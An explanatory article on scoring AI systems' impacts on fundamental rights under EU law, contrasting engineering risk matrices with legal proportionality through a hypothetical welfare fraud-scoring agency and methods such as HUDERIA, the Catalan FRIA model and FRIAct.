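# Can rights infringements by AI systems be scored like engineering hazards?

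## Two ways to judge what an AI system does to rights

Public bodies and companies use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, who gets an interview and whose claim deserves a closer look. European Union law requires many of these organisations to judge in advance how such a system will affect people's fundamental rights, including privacy, equal treatment and access to a court. There are two established ways to do this. Safety engineers score each possible harm by how likely and how severe it is, while courts ask whether a limit on a right has a good enough justification.

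A hypothetical welfare agency pays benefits to 40,000 people. It buys software that reads their records, scores each person for suspected fraud and sends the 1,000 highest scorers each year to investigators, who ask for bank statements and sometimes visit homes. Some of those 1,000 will have done nothing wrong, and a few may lose their benefits for weeks because of a mistake. An engineer would want to know how often these errors happen and how much harm they do. A lawyer would want to know why the agency is allowed to search 40,000 people's records, and whether random checks would catch as much fraud. Eliminating the errors would remove most of the engineer's worry but leave much of the lawyer's, because the software is intended to profile people and prompt home visits.

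### Risk as engineers use the word

A hazard is a possible source of harm, in engineering usually a malfunction or a misuse. Risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A metal press makes a short example:

- The closing jaws are the hazard, and without a guard they crush an operator's hand about once in ten years.
- A light curtain that stops the press when a hand comes near cuts this to once in a thousand years, and what remains is the residual risk.

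Engineers often lack figures this exact, so they sort likelihood and severity into bands and look up the risk level for each pair of bands in a grid called a risk matrix. The unguarded press might be rated high risk because a crushed hand is "possible" and "serious". Installing the light curtain might change "possible" to "rare" and lower the risk to medium. When engineers have figures, they can calculate expected harm by multiplying the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adding the results. The light curtain reduces the expected number of crushed hands from 0.1 to 0.001 a year. Somebody then has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable.

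All of this treats the harm as an unwanted event that may never happen. That description fits a press well and the welfare agency's mistaken benefit stops reasonably well. It doesn't fit the scoring of 40,000 people, which is deliberate and certain to happen.

### Rights and their limits

Lawyers begin with interference, which is any act that limits a right, justified or not. A violation is an interference that cannot be justified and is therefore unlawful. The agency interferes with the privacy of every recipient whose file the software reads. Whether it also violates their privacy depends on whether its reasons justify the interference.

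Traditionally, a right is treated as either violated or not, while risk comes in degrees. Malgieri and Santos (2025) describe this contrast in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* and then try to soften it. They place interferences on a spectrum from mere "social contacts" to violations, and argue that assessors can and should measure where a given interference lies. This somewhat resembles legal practice, where a judge weighing an interference has to form a view of how serious it is before deciding whether it violates a right.

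Freedom from torture and freedom from slavery are absolute rights, which means no aim can justify limiting them. Most rights that AI systems affect, including private life, data protection and freedom of expression, are qualified, so a public authority may limit them for a sufficient reason. Even a qualified right has an essence, a core that EU law protects from any limitation. If the agency's rules barred people flagged by the software from ever going to court, no amount of fraud prevention could justify the ban.

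Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Union's bill of rights, combines these conditions. A limitation must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be proportionate and necessary. It must also genuinely serve either an objective of general interest that the Union recognises or the protection of other people's rights. The Charter binds EU institutions, and also member states when they implement EU law, as the agency does when it processes personal data under the Union's data protection rules. It applies to private companies mostly through legislation that gives effect to it.

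Lawyers break the proportionality requirement down into a test. It presupposes a legitimate aim, here the protection of public money against fraud, and then has three steps:

1. Suitability: the measure must help to achieve the aim, so the software has to find fraud.
2. Necessity: no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim as well.
3. Balancing: the gain in the aim must justify the cost to the right.

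A system must pass every step. If software finds no more fraud than random selection would, it fails the suitability step, even if the intrusion is mild. In a risk score, by contrast, a low likelihood can offset a high severity.

### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adopts the engineering definition of risk. Article 3(2), which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Other articles apply the word to health, safety and fundamental rights. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) trace the definition to a technical approach that presupposes calculation, and they point out that it fits awkwardly with rights such as those to a fair trial or good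 administration. The "combination" also doesn't have to be a multiplication. They find no specific method for calculating a risk in the documents they trace, from the impact assessment that accompanied the Act to the European Commission's recent guidelines.

The same list of definitions also has a trace of the lawyers' approach. A "serious incident" includes serious harm to someone's health or to property. It also includes the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, but here the definition omits the word "serious", so an infringement counts whatever its severity.

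Four articles of the Act matter most to anyone making or reviewing a judgement about rights, and they tend to support different approaches.

Article 5 bans certain practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine of them, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition at work and in education, and, as the latest addition, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, says in *Prohibited practices* that the listed practices "inherently violate fundamental rights". This resembles the logic of absolute rights, but some of the bans also depend on probability or purpose. Gasiola and colleagues note that the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities covers a system that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant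 harm, and that the ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for medical or safety reasons. The welfare agency has to check Article 5 before any other article, because benefit fraud can be a crime and one of the nine bans covers predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits.

Article 6(3) helps decide which systems count as "high-risk", the category that carries most of the Act's duties. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including evaluating whether people are eligible for public benefits. A system on that list is high-risk unless it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This test sets a threshold on a risk estimate, which the provider, the company that supplies the system, makes and documents itself. Gasiola and colleagues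 warn that this allows "risk hacking", because whoever gains from a low score helps choose how to measure the risk. But according to the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. If the agency's software counts as evaluating eligibility, it will therefore stay in the category however small the estimated probability of harm.

Of the four provisions, Article 9 is the closest to pure engineering. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. They must identify the known and foreseeable risks, estimate them, adopt measures against them, and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires both the residual risk "associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. The article covers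 only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. It therefore does not cover the agency's decision to investigate welfare recipients by profile, which better design cannot change.

There is no numerical threshold for "acceptable" risk. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects acceptable residual risk to proportionality and to the safety regulation rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". That rule is a kind of proportionality test, but it compares the cost of one more safeguard with the risk it would remove, while a court compares the aim of the whole measure with the right it limits. A provider can therefore pass the engineering test with a system that should never have been put into use.

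Article 27 turns to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use from public bodies, from private firms that provide public services, and from deployers of systems for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. High-risk systems in critical infrastructure are exempt. The European Commission's text of *Article 27* lists six contents:

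- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the categories of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the measures the deployer will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain.

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results. Article 27 refers to an "impact on fundamental rights", which is broad enough to cover deliberate interference, but the fourth item narrows this to "risks of harm". None of the six items requires the deployer to consider whether a milder measure would be enough, so an agency could complete them all conscientiously without explaining why it needs the software.

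That question does appear in older law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment where processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and it tells organisations to consider the likelihood and severity of such risks, much as the AI Act does. But Article 35(7) also requires a separate assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, so one document contains both methods. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, a deployer may copy or cross-reference the relevant parts of its data protection assessment in its FRIA. The agency can easily add its reasons to the file this way, but the amendments do not require it to.

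The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess "negative effects for the exercise of fundamental rights", again with attention to severity and probability. Malgieri and Santos count at least four wordings for very similar ideas across the three laws and call the result chaos. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also vary the wording, using "risk" for health and safety but "adverse impact" for fundamental rights, although Article 6(3) of the AI Act makes no such distinction.

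Gasiola and colleagues think the two ways of judging fit together. They read the AI Act as first balancing a system's potential harm to rights against its purpose, which gives the anticipated risk, and then weighing the reduction of that risk against the burden of regulation. The exceptions in Article 5 support this reading, since the same emotion recognition software moves from banned to high-risk when its purpose is medical. This is a persuasive account of how legislators drew the categories, but it has a drawback as guidance for a deployer. Article 3(2) mentions only the probability and severity of harm, and a "risk" with the benefits already subtracted hides the comparison that a court would want spelled out.

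### When the duties apply

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation moved the dates for high-risk systems but did not change most of the other dates.

| Duty under the AI Act | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, first eight bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
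| Article 5, ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 6(3), 9 and 27 for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 9 for AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | unchanged |

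Deployers' assessments under Article 27 are therefore due from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* confirms this date and presents a draft questionnaire for the assessments. If the welfare agency puts its software into service before then and the design does not change significantly, it has until August 2030, as shown in the last row of the table.

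Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies. The October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline (2025) confirms that the standards were late, with two missed deadlines and only one finished standard, on quality management. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the postponement lengthens the wait for important safeguards. The postponement gives the agency more time only for the FRIA and the notification. The GDPR and the Charter already bind it, so it owes a justification now, but the structured forecast of harms that the AI Act adds comes later.

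### One question that is really three

The question of whether an organisation can score rights infringements like engineering hazards combines three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

A risk matrix requires severities that can at least be ranked. Someone has to be able to say, for example, that losing a month's benefit is worse than a home visit, and to place an unfair hearing in the same ranking. The result is an ordinal scale, such as low, medium and high, which shows the order of severities but not how far apart they are.

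Adding harms to rights together, or weighing them against the money saved from fraud, requires a cardinal scale, on which differences or ratios are meaningful, as they are in euros or metres. The same scale would have to cover rights as different as privacy and a fair trial. If no such scale exists, the rights are incommensurable, though people may still be able to compare them in some other way.

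Expected harm counts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crushed hand as a thousandth of a crushed hand, which is a sensible way to decide which machine guard to buy. The same calculation can be done just as easily if the agency's software gives each family it flags a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its income without cause. But however low the probability was, a family that does lose its income can still ask what right the agency had to take it.

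## Stating the interference before estimating anything

Engineers and lawyers can start from the same written statement of what the organisation does, to whom, and which right this limits. "Privacy risk: medium" is useless to both. "The agency reads the records of 40,000 recipients, which limits their rights to private life and data protection" is better because it gives an engineer a number to work with and lets a judge ask for the agency's reasons.

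Assessment forms often fail to name the right at stake. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, finds this weakness in a Dutch interior ministry questionnaire, which asks about bias, data quality and security without tying them to particular rights. A security flaw might expose someone's medical history, or it might not affect anyone's rights, and the assessor can't tell which without naming the right. The Dutch form also asks for a law that "explicitly and clearly" allows the algorithm. Mantelero thinks neither the AI Act nor the protection of rights in general requires this. A public body such as the welfare agency should still write down its legal basis, because Article 52(1) of the Charter requires one for any limitation of a right.

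The agency's list might begin like this:

| What happens, and to whom | Right under the Charter | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads and scores the records of 40,000 recipients | Private life (Article 7), data protection (Article 8) | Always |
| Investigators ask 1,000 people a year for bank statements and visit some of their homes | Private life and home (Article 7), data protection (Article 8) | Always |
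| The agency stops the benefits of someone entitled to them, because the software mixed up two records | Social assistance (Article 34) | On failure |
| A flagged person cannot find out why, and so cannot contest the decision | Effective remedy (Article 47) | Always, if the agency gives no reasons |

### Failures and built-in interferences

Some of these entries describe mistakes, while others describe the system working as intended. To tell them apart, an assessor can imagine software that never makes an error and ask which entries would remain. For example, police cameras may compare every passing face with a list of wanted people. A wrong match, which may get an innocent person stopped and questioned, is a failure that better software makes rarer. Other interferences are built in and would remain even with perfect accuracy. The cameras scan everyone else's face whenever they are on. Orwat,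 Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that such systems often process the data of very many people to identify a few, and implicitly cast suspicion on the innocent. The systems may also discourage people from expressing opinions in public.

An interference with rights that is built into a system is certain to happen. PANELFIT's *The notion of risk*, part of a set of European guidelines on data protection, puts its likelihood at 100% and contrasts this with cybersecurity. A security team protects its organisation from attackers, whereas data protection law requires the organisation to protect people from its own processing.

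A likelihood score adds nothing here, because multiplying a severity by one leaves it unchanged. The score can also mislead. An assessor who takes "privacy risk" to mean a leak will estimate how often hackers or careless staff expose the files and find that this is rare. The form will then show a low risk to privacy for a system that reads 40,000 people's files.

Reducing failures can even worsen the built-in interference. The agency could probably avoid some mix-ups by adding bank and telephone data on all 40,000 recipients. An assessment that lists only errors would count this as an improvement.

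Discrimination can be a fault or a built-in interference. If the software flags single mothers too often because it learned from the files of investigators who singled them out, engineers can try to correct that fault. But suppose single mothers do misreport their income slightly more often than other recipients. Accurate software may then flag them more often, and an honest single mother gets more home visits because of what other people did. Orwat and colleagues describe this as statistical discrimination, in which an organisation uses a protected trait, or a stand-in for one, to evaluate individuals for the sake of efficiency. Error-free software would still do this, so it is a built-in interference even if nobody at the agency wanted it.

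### Whether built-in effects belong in the assessment

Mantelero argues that a FRIA should examine harmful decisions caused by problems in the design, context or functioning of the algorithm. An automated decision about free health care always affects the right to health, he writes, but the assessment should look at cases such as a biased algorithm that denies people treatment. He contrasts this with the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire for automated decisions, which looks at the decision's general effect on people's rights and freedoms.

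The narrower scope makes sense only where software takes over a job that somebody was already doing. Someone has to decide who gets free treatment, and the decision affects patients whether a clerk or a program makes it. Blaming the software for all of those effects would make every system in a hospital look dangerous and wouldn't help anyone choose between two of them. But if no clerk at the agency ever read and ranked all 40,000 files in search of fraud, the ranking is an effect of the software, and an assessment of faults would leave it out.

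Mantelero's article partly allows for such effects. He reads "impact" in Article 27 as covering any kind of restriction of a right, and he wants assessors to ask at the start, and again at the end, whether a solution without AI would be enough. The agency would therefore probably have to mention the mass scoring when it explains why it wants the software, but it might never assess how serious the scoring is. The agency would do better to compare using the system with what it would do otherwise, and list every interference the system adds, whether or not a fault causes it.

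### Sorting the entries into three groups

Article 5 of the AI Act already settles some entries, such as real-time face recognition by police in public places, which it bans with narrow exceptions. Gasiola and colleagues note that this ban is based only on the severity of the impact on rights. A police force can't avoid the ban by showing that wrong matches are unlikely.

A second group consists of clear violations that Article 5 doesn't mention, such as a rule keeping flagged recipients out of court. No aim could justify that rule. An assessor who gave it a high severity and a low likelihood would only be documenting a plan to break the law, and the agency has to drop the rule whatever its score.

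The remaining entries are uncertain, meaning an informed lawyer could not confidently say whether a court would accept them. The scoring of 40,000 recipients is probably one of these.

The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave argue that only uncertain cases are fit for risk assessment. They were writing about the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, but the argument applies equally well to a FRIA. They see fundamental rights as moral boundaries, and any unjustified crossing as a serious wrong. Malgieri and Santos report that Yeung and Bygrave still distinguish violations by culpability, number of people affected and magnitude, so that reading one private letter is a smaller matter than reading five years of diaries. But they deny that these differences put violations on a simple scale from trivial to serious. Mantelero, who calls their interpretation more restrictive, quotes their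 conclusion that processing which would clearly violate rights cannot lawfully proceed. In their view, probability and severity matter for the "borderline" cases, where a higher risk calls for stricter safeguards.

"Probability" here means the chance that an act is unlawful, whereas earlier it meant the chance that a harmful event occurs. Suppose the agency's lawyers see a 30% chance that a court would reject the scoring altogether. Multiplying this by 40,000 recipients gives 12,000 expected violations, but that is not a possible outcome, because the scoring violates the rights of either all 40,000 people or none of them. The 30% measures the lawyers' doubt, which is a good reason to seek advice or start with a smaller system, but it should not go in the same column as the rate of wrong matches.

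Malgieri and Santos object that somebody has to decide which violations are clear, and that Yeung and Bygrave offer little guidance beyond comparison with cases that are already clear. Malgieri and Santos would rather measure how serious each interference is. In their example, someone stares at a stranger in a crowd, then films that person there, then in their living room, and finally in their toilet. Nearly everyone would call the last a violation, but it is less obvious where violations begin.

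The sorting can't be a complete method, but it is useful as a first filter because it stops an assessor from spending a week estimating the likelihood of something the agency is not allowed to do at all. Its weakness is that a plainly unlawful practice can be labelled "uncertain" because management likes it. A reviewer should therefore ask who did the sorting and on what legal advice.

### Whether a right can be "at risk"

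Some critics object to the phrase "risk to a right" itself. In *A risk to a right?*, van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit (2016) discuss the proposal that became the GDPR and warn that merging risk and rights could change the meaning of both in ways that are hard to predict. This could happen at the welfare agency. A recipient's right to privacy does not shrink when the software reads her file. She still has the whole right, and the open questions are whether someone will limit it and whether they are permitted to. An agency that forgets this may start to treat rights like a stock of goods, where a small expected loss each year is part of doing business.

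Gellert (2017), in *Why the GDPR Risk-Based Approach is About Compliance Risk*, also offers a way to make sense of the phrase "risk to a right". Malgieri and Santos summarise his view as meaning a risk of not complying with the GDPR's principles. The assessor can then look for something definite, such as the agency keeping files for longer than it needs them. This reading also covers built-in interferences, since an organisation can break the rules on purpose.

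However, the agency has to follow those principles whether the risk of breaking them is high or low, so it can use the estimate only to decide where to be most careful. "Compliance risk" also tends to suggest fines and lawsuits, which are risks to the agency. Those risks may be small even when the harm to recipients is large, because people who never learn that software flagged them are unlikely to sue.

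Orwat and colleagues make a broader case against quantifying and aggregating risks to rights. They argue that a regulator who tolerates an error rate accepts that some people will suffer discrimination from a system that has passed all its checks, and that this denies those people equal moral worth. They also worry that a metric can make a value judgement look like a fact, and that assessors may ignore whatever they can't count, including the option of using no AI at all. Even the choice of which errors to reduce is a value judgement. Doctors usually try hardest to avoid missing a disease, while criminal courts try hardest to avoid convicting the innocent. Under the AI Act, much of this judgement falls to private companies, although courts and legislators normally decide when someone may limit a right.

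These are serious objections to basing the decision on a number alone, but weaker objections to counting. Human investigators also stop benefits by mistake, and an agency that doesn't record how often can't tell whether software would make more or fewer mistakes. Gasiola and colleagues add that regulators who don't want to intervene against every AI system need some way to distinguish between them. Courts also measure interference, and Malgieri and Santos quote the EU Court of Justice's 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net*, which calls for "measuring the seriousness of the interference" before comparing it with the importance of the aim. The agency can count wrongful benefit stops without accepting them, but if it calls ten a year acceptable, it needs a reason it could give to any of the people affected.

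A further problem with borrowing from safety regulation is that it traditionally separates expert estimates from political decisions. Experts estimate the chance of an accident at a nuclear plant, and politicians decide whether the plant is worth it. For rights, the estimate already includes some of the political decision, because whether routinely scoring people counts as a harm depends on how much one values being left alone. For example, legislators negotiated the AI Act's list of high-risk uses rather than deriving it from a formula.

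For failures, the agency can largely restore the division by defining the harm before anyone counts cases. It could define the harm as "a benefit stop for a person who was entitled to payment" and check for it by re-examining a random sample of cases. Defining it as "a benefit stop that the agency later reverses" would miss everyone who never appeals. Built-in interferences leave no likelihood to estimate, but the assessor can still describe how many people they affect and how badly.

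### Which event the probability describes

The likelihood of a failure depends heavily on how the assessor defines the event. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained on 40% of similar past days, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. Likewise, the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher.

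Suppose that each decision has a 0.1% chance of a wrongful outcome and that an organisation makes 10,000 independent decisions a year:

- The probability of a wrongful outcome in any one decision is 0.001, or one in a thousand.
- The expected number of wrongful outcomes in the year is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.
- The probability of no wrongful outcome all year is 0.999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, which is about 0.000045. The probability of at least one is therefore about 99.995%.

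An assessor could rate this system "rare" or "almost certain" on a risk matrix without making an arithmetic error, depending on which event they choose to score. Anyone who wants a low score therefore has an obvious reason to manipulate that choice.

The reported rate also depends on the comparison group. If the welfare agency wrongly stops the benefits of ten people in a year, it can report this as one in 4,000 recipients or as one in 100 people the software flagged. Both figures are averages. If eight of the ten are among 2,000 recipients with irregular earnings, the rate in that group is one in 250, compared with one in 19,000 for everyone else.

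"At least one wrongful outcome in a year" is a better event for a reviewer than "this decision goes wrong", but in a large system its probability is nearly 100% whether there are ten wrongful outcomes a year or a thousand. That probability also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose they all come from a faulty database update, which happens in one year out of ten and causes 100 wrongful outcomes among that year's 10,000 decisions. Each decision still has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, and the average is still ten wrongful outcomes a year. But the chance of at least one in a given year falls to 10%, and the agency needs enough staff to correct 100 cases at once.

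A reviewer should therefore demand an estimate of the probability that a named wrongful outcome will happen to at least one person during a year of the planned use. The assessment should also give the expected number of people affected, the rate in the most exposed group, and whether errors are likely to come all at once. Gasiola and colleagues similarly recommend estimates under several interpretations of probability. The period and frequency of use, which a FRIA must state anyway, are two of the inputs. If the errors are independent, the agency's entry could read: "We expect to stop the benefits of ten entitled people a year, eight of them among the 2,000 recipients with irregular earnings. This will almost certainly happen to at least one person in any given year."

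## Scoring the severity and likelihood of each impact

The welfare agency now expects to stop the benefits of ten entitled people a year by mistake, but a reviewer still can't tell how bad that is. The harm is much smaller if those people wait a weekend for their money than if they fall behind with the rent and lose their homes. The agency therefore has to rate severity as well as likelihood, although severity has no natural unit.

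Public bodies and researchers have published several methods for assessing the severity and likelihood of an impact. They largely agree on rating how grave the impact is, how many people it reaches and how hard it is to undo. They disagree about whether to record the ratings in words or numbers, and whether to keep a separate result for each right.

### Gravity, numbers and remedy

Much of this work goes back to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of standards for companies that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under Principle 14, a company judges the severity of an impact by three things:

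- scale, meaning how grave the impact is;
- scope, meaning how many people it affects;
- irremediable character, meaning any limit on restoring people to a position at least as good as the one they had before.

If an agency stops people's benefits by mistake, the harm might be grave in scale, because they can't buy food, but small in scope, because it affects ten people. Whether the agency can remedy the harm depends on how quickly it notices the mistake. Back payment restores the money but doesn't recover a flat lost in the meantime.

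The Principles contain no formula for combining the three. Under the UN's guidance on them, one characteristic is enough to make an impact potentially severe, so a single death is severe even though its scope is one person. A company that can't deal with every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irremediable if it waited. The company's own staff draw up this order of work with help from human rights experts and the people affected.

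The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adapted this approach to AI. Its committee on AI adopted the HUDERIA methodology in November 2024. The name is short for an assessment of the impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA isn't legally binding, and it has four parts:

1. In the context-based risk analysis, the assessors examine the system's purpose, design and setting, and decide how much further assessment it needs.
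2. In the stakeholder engagement process, they identify the people whom the system may affect and consult them.
3. In the risk and impact assessment, they judge each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability.
4. In the mitigation plan, they choose measures against the harms, along with ways for people to obtain a remedy.

The team repeats the work as the system or its setting changes. This produces a ranked set of harms and a plan for dealing with them, but the methodology doesn't prescribe a numerical formula. Its most useful feature is probably that consultation starts before rating. Agency officials may think of a three-week benefit stop as a delay, and a few conversations with recipients could change that view before anyone rates the harm "moderate". The drawback is that two teams using the same four criteria can still set the boundary between moderate and serious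 in different places.

### Four ratings for each right

In work led by Mantelero, the Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025) designed a more structured procedure for Article 27 of the AI Act and tested it with a network of data protection officers. The guide *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, by Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), divides an assessment into planning, risk analysis and risk management.

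During planning, the assessors describe the system and look for sources of risk in the software, the other technology it depends on and the place where people will use it. A cancer detection system, for example, may be well designed and still miss tumours because the hospital's scanner produces poor images. If it's clear at this stage that nobody's rights are in danger, the assessment can stop.

Otherwise the assessors move on to the analysis and take each affected right in turn. DPD en Xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the Catalan model with a data protection impact assessment, contains the tables for this step. There are four ratings for each right:

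- probability, or how likely the harm is;
- exposure, or how much of the relevant population could suffer it;
- gravity, or how serious it would be for those people;
- effort, or how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

The assessors rate probability, exposure, gravity and effort as low, medium, high or very high. One table combines probability and exposure into a likelihood, and another combines gravity and effort into a severity. A third table combines likelihood and severity into the overall impact on the right being assessed, again on four levels. The four ratings can occur in 256 combinations, so many different combinations produce the same impact level, and a reviewer needs to see the ratings and the reasons for them.

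For two of the welfare agency's entries, the ratings might be as follows.

| Rating | An entitled person loses benefits by mistake | Software reads and scores every recipient's records |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Very high: almost certain to happen to someone each year | Very high: part of the design |
| Exposure | Low: about 10 of 40,000 recipients | Very high: all 40,000 recipients |
| Gravity | High: some people can't pay for rent or food | Medium: the software examines private finances, though most people notice nothing |
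| Effort | Medium: back payment takes weeks | High: people who don't know about the scoring can't object to it |

Scoring probability and exposure separately is better than using a single likelihood score. The mistaken stops are almost certain to happen but affect very few people, and a single score couldn't record both facts. For the mass scoring, both ratings are at the top of the scale and can't fall much unless the agency reads fewer files, so the discussion rightly turns to gravity. Another assessor could reasonably call the gravity high, since the software examines the finances of people nobody suspects of anything.

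Exposure is a share of a population, however, so a harm that falls on a small minority, such as the 2,000 recipients with irregular earnings, can look minor unless the agency rates that group separately.

In the last phase the assessors choose safeguards and rate each right again to get the residual risk. Mantelero and colleagues hold that an organisation proves a safeguard works by comparing the levels before and after. The comparison proves this only if the assessors can justify the new rating. A phone call to the recipient before any benefit stop may lower the probability by preventing mistakes. Continuing to pay people while they appeal makes each mistake less grave but doesn't prevent any. A complaints form at most reduces the effort of putting a mistake right. For every safeguard, a reviewer should therefore ask which of the four ratings it changes and how.

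The model doesn't give the system an overall score. Mantelero and colleagues explain that a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression don't make a medium impact overall, because a small effect on one right can't compensate for a large effect on another. Their approach differs from cybersecurity practice, where an overall score is normal.

They also insist that the work needs experts in fundamental rights, AI design and the social setting. Organisations tried the model on four real cases, in education, staff management, health care and welfare services. According to Politecnico di Torino, Mantelero's university, people with the right background could complete a first round with limited effort and without a long checklist. That is encouraging, but Mantelero designed the model, so his university is not an independent source. The cases also tested only whether people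 could carry out the procedure. Showing whether the ratings were right would require following the systems for some time after deployment.

On 7 October 2026 the Catalan authority released free software that guides organisations through the model. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes version 1.0.0, which runs on Windows, macOS and Linux in Catalan, Spanish or English. The user describes the system, selects the affected rights, enters the four ratings for each and adds safeguards. The program then recalculates the residual risk and exports a report as a PDF or Word file. It runs on the user's own computer and makes no remote connections, which matters to an organisation recording its own system's weaknesses.

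The software makes the lookups consistent and the paperwork quicker, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a lost month of benefits is "high" or "very high". The authority states that "the results depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization". *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that reducing these assessments to a simple checklist is tempting and dangerous. Drop-down menus probably increase the temptation, because a completed form looks the same whether the user spent an afternoon or a month on it.

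### Keeping the levels in words

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts the method for researchers who apply for EU funding. The European Commission hosts the May 2026 note, but it isn't official EU guidance. It contains one questionnaire for the researchers and another for the ethics reviewers who check their work, so that at least one person independent of the project sees the ratings.

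The note uses four verbal levels for each right and rejects both numbers and averages. One of its examples shows why separate ratings are useful. An AI system for personalised medicine trained on data in which some groups hardly appear may harm both the right to health and the right to non-discrimination. The effect on most patients' treatment might be moderate, while the effect on equality is very serious because the errors fall on people whom medicine already serves badly. A reviewer who reads "very high" beside non-discrimination can see which right is most affected, which an average of 2.5 would hide.

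A research funder with 300 applications can't easily sort them by a set of verbal ratings, and a bank's risk committee may want a fixed threshold above which a project has to stop. Numerical scores meet both needs, provided that arithmetic on the ratings is valid.

### FRIAct and the fictitious bank

The most detailed numerical method is FRIAct, which Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues present in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*. They designed it for deployers, who are meant to fill it in with a team of legal, technical and ethical experts. It consists of a questionnaire about the system and a matrix of Charter rights.

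Most scored questions offer a choice of answers, each with a risk level or range of levels on a scale of 1 to 10. For instance, if a person makes the decision and the AI system only adds information, the assessor chooses 1 or 2. If a person can override the system's decision, the level is between 5 and 10. If no one can override it, the answer is "blocking", and the assessment stops until someone changes the design. Each section's score is the average of its levels, and the Questionnaire Risk Indicator (QRI) is the average of the section scores.

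In the matrix, the assessor gives each affected right scores from 1 to 10:

- Intensity is the worst credible harm to the right, from "negligible" (1–2) to "catastrophic" (9–10).
- Effort of remediation is what it would take to repair the harm, from "trivial" to "nearly impracticable".
- Likelihood is the chance that the system makes an error that harms the right, from "rare" to "almost certain".
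- Robustness, which the assessor adds only after deployment, is 10 minus the system's performance score. A system with 80% accuracy gets 10 − 8 = 2.

The calculation for each right is then:

- Severity = (intensity + effort) ÷ 2
- Probability of occurrence = likelihood before deployment, or (likelihood + robustness) ÷ 2 afterwards
- Impact significance = severity × probability of occurrence
- FRIAct score = 0.3 × QRI (as a percentage) + 0.7 × impact significance

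A score below 50 passes. From 50 up to 75, the organisation has to add safeguards or monitoring and repeat the assessment. At 75 or above, it can't develop the system as planned. Cosentini and colleagues say these thresholds and the weights of 0.3 and 0.7 are arbitrary, and offer them as a starting point.

They demonstrate the method on LoanLens, a fictitious system that staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo helped design. A conventional machine learning model gives each loan applicant a credit score. A chatbot built on generative AI then combines the score with the applicant's documents and answers a bank employee's questions. The employee makes the final decision and can override the score, but must give a reason.

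The six sections of the questionnaire score between 1.0, for human oversight, and 7.5, for the deployment process, which reflects the complexity of joining the two technologies. Their average is 3.1, or 31%. The matrix before deployment comes out like this:

| Charter right | Intensity | Effort | Severity | Likelihood | Impact significance | FRIAct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity; freedom to conduct a business; property; integration of persons with disabilities; access to services of general economic interest | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 13.5 |
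| Family and professional life | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 12.8 |
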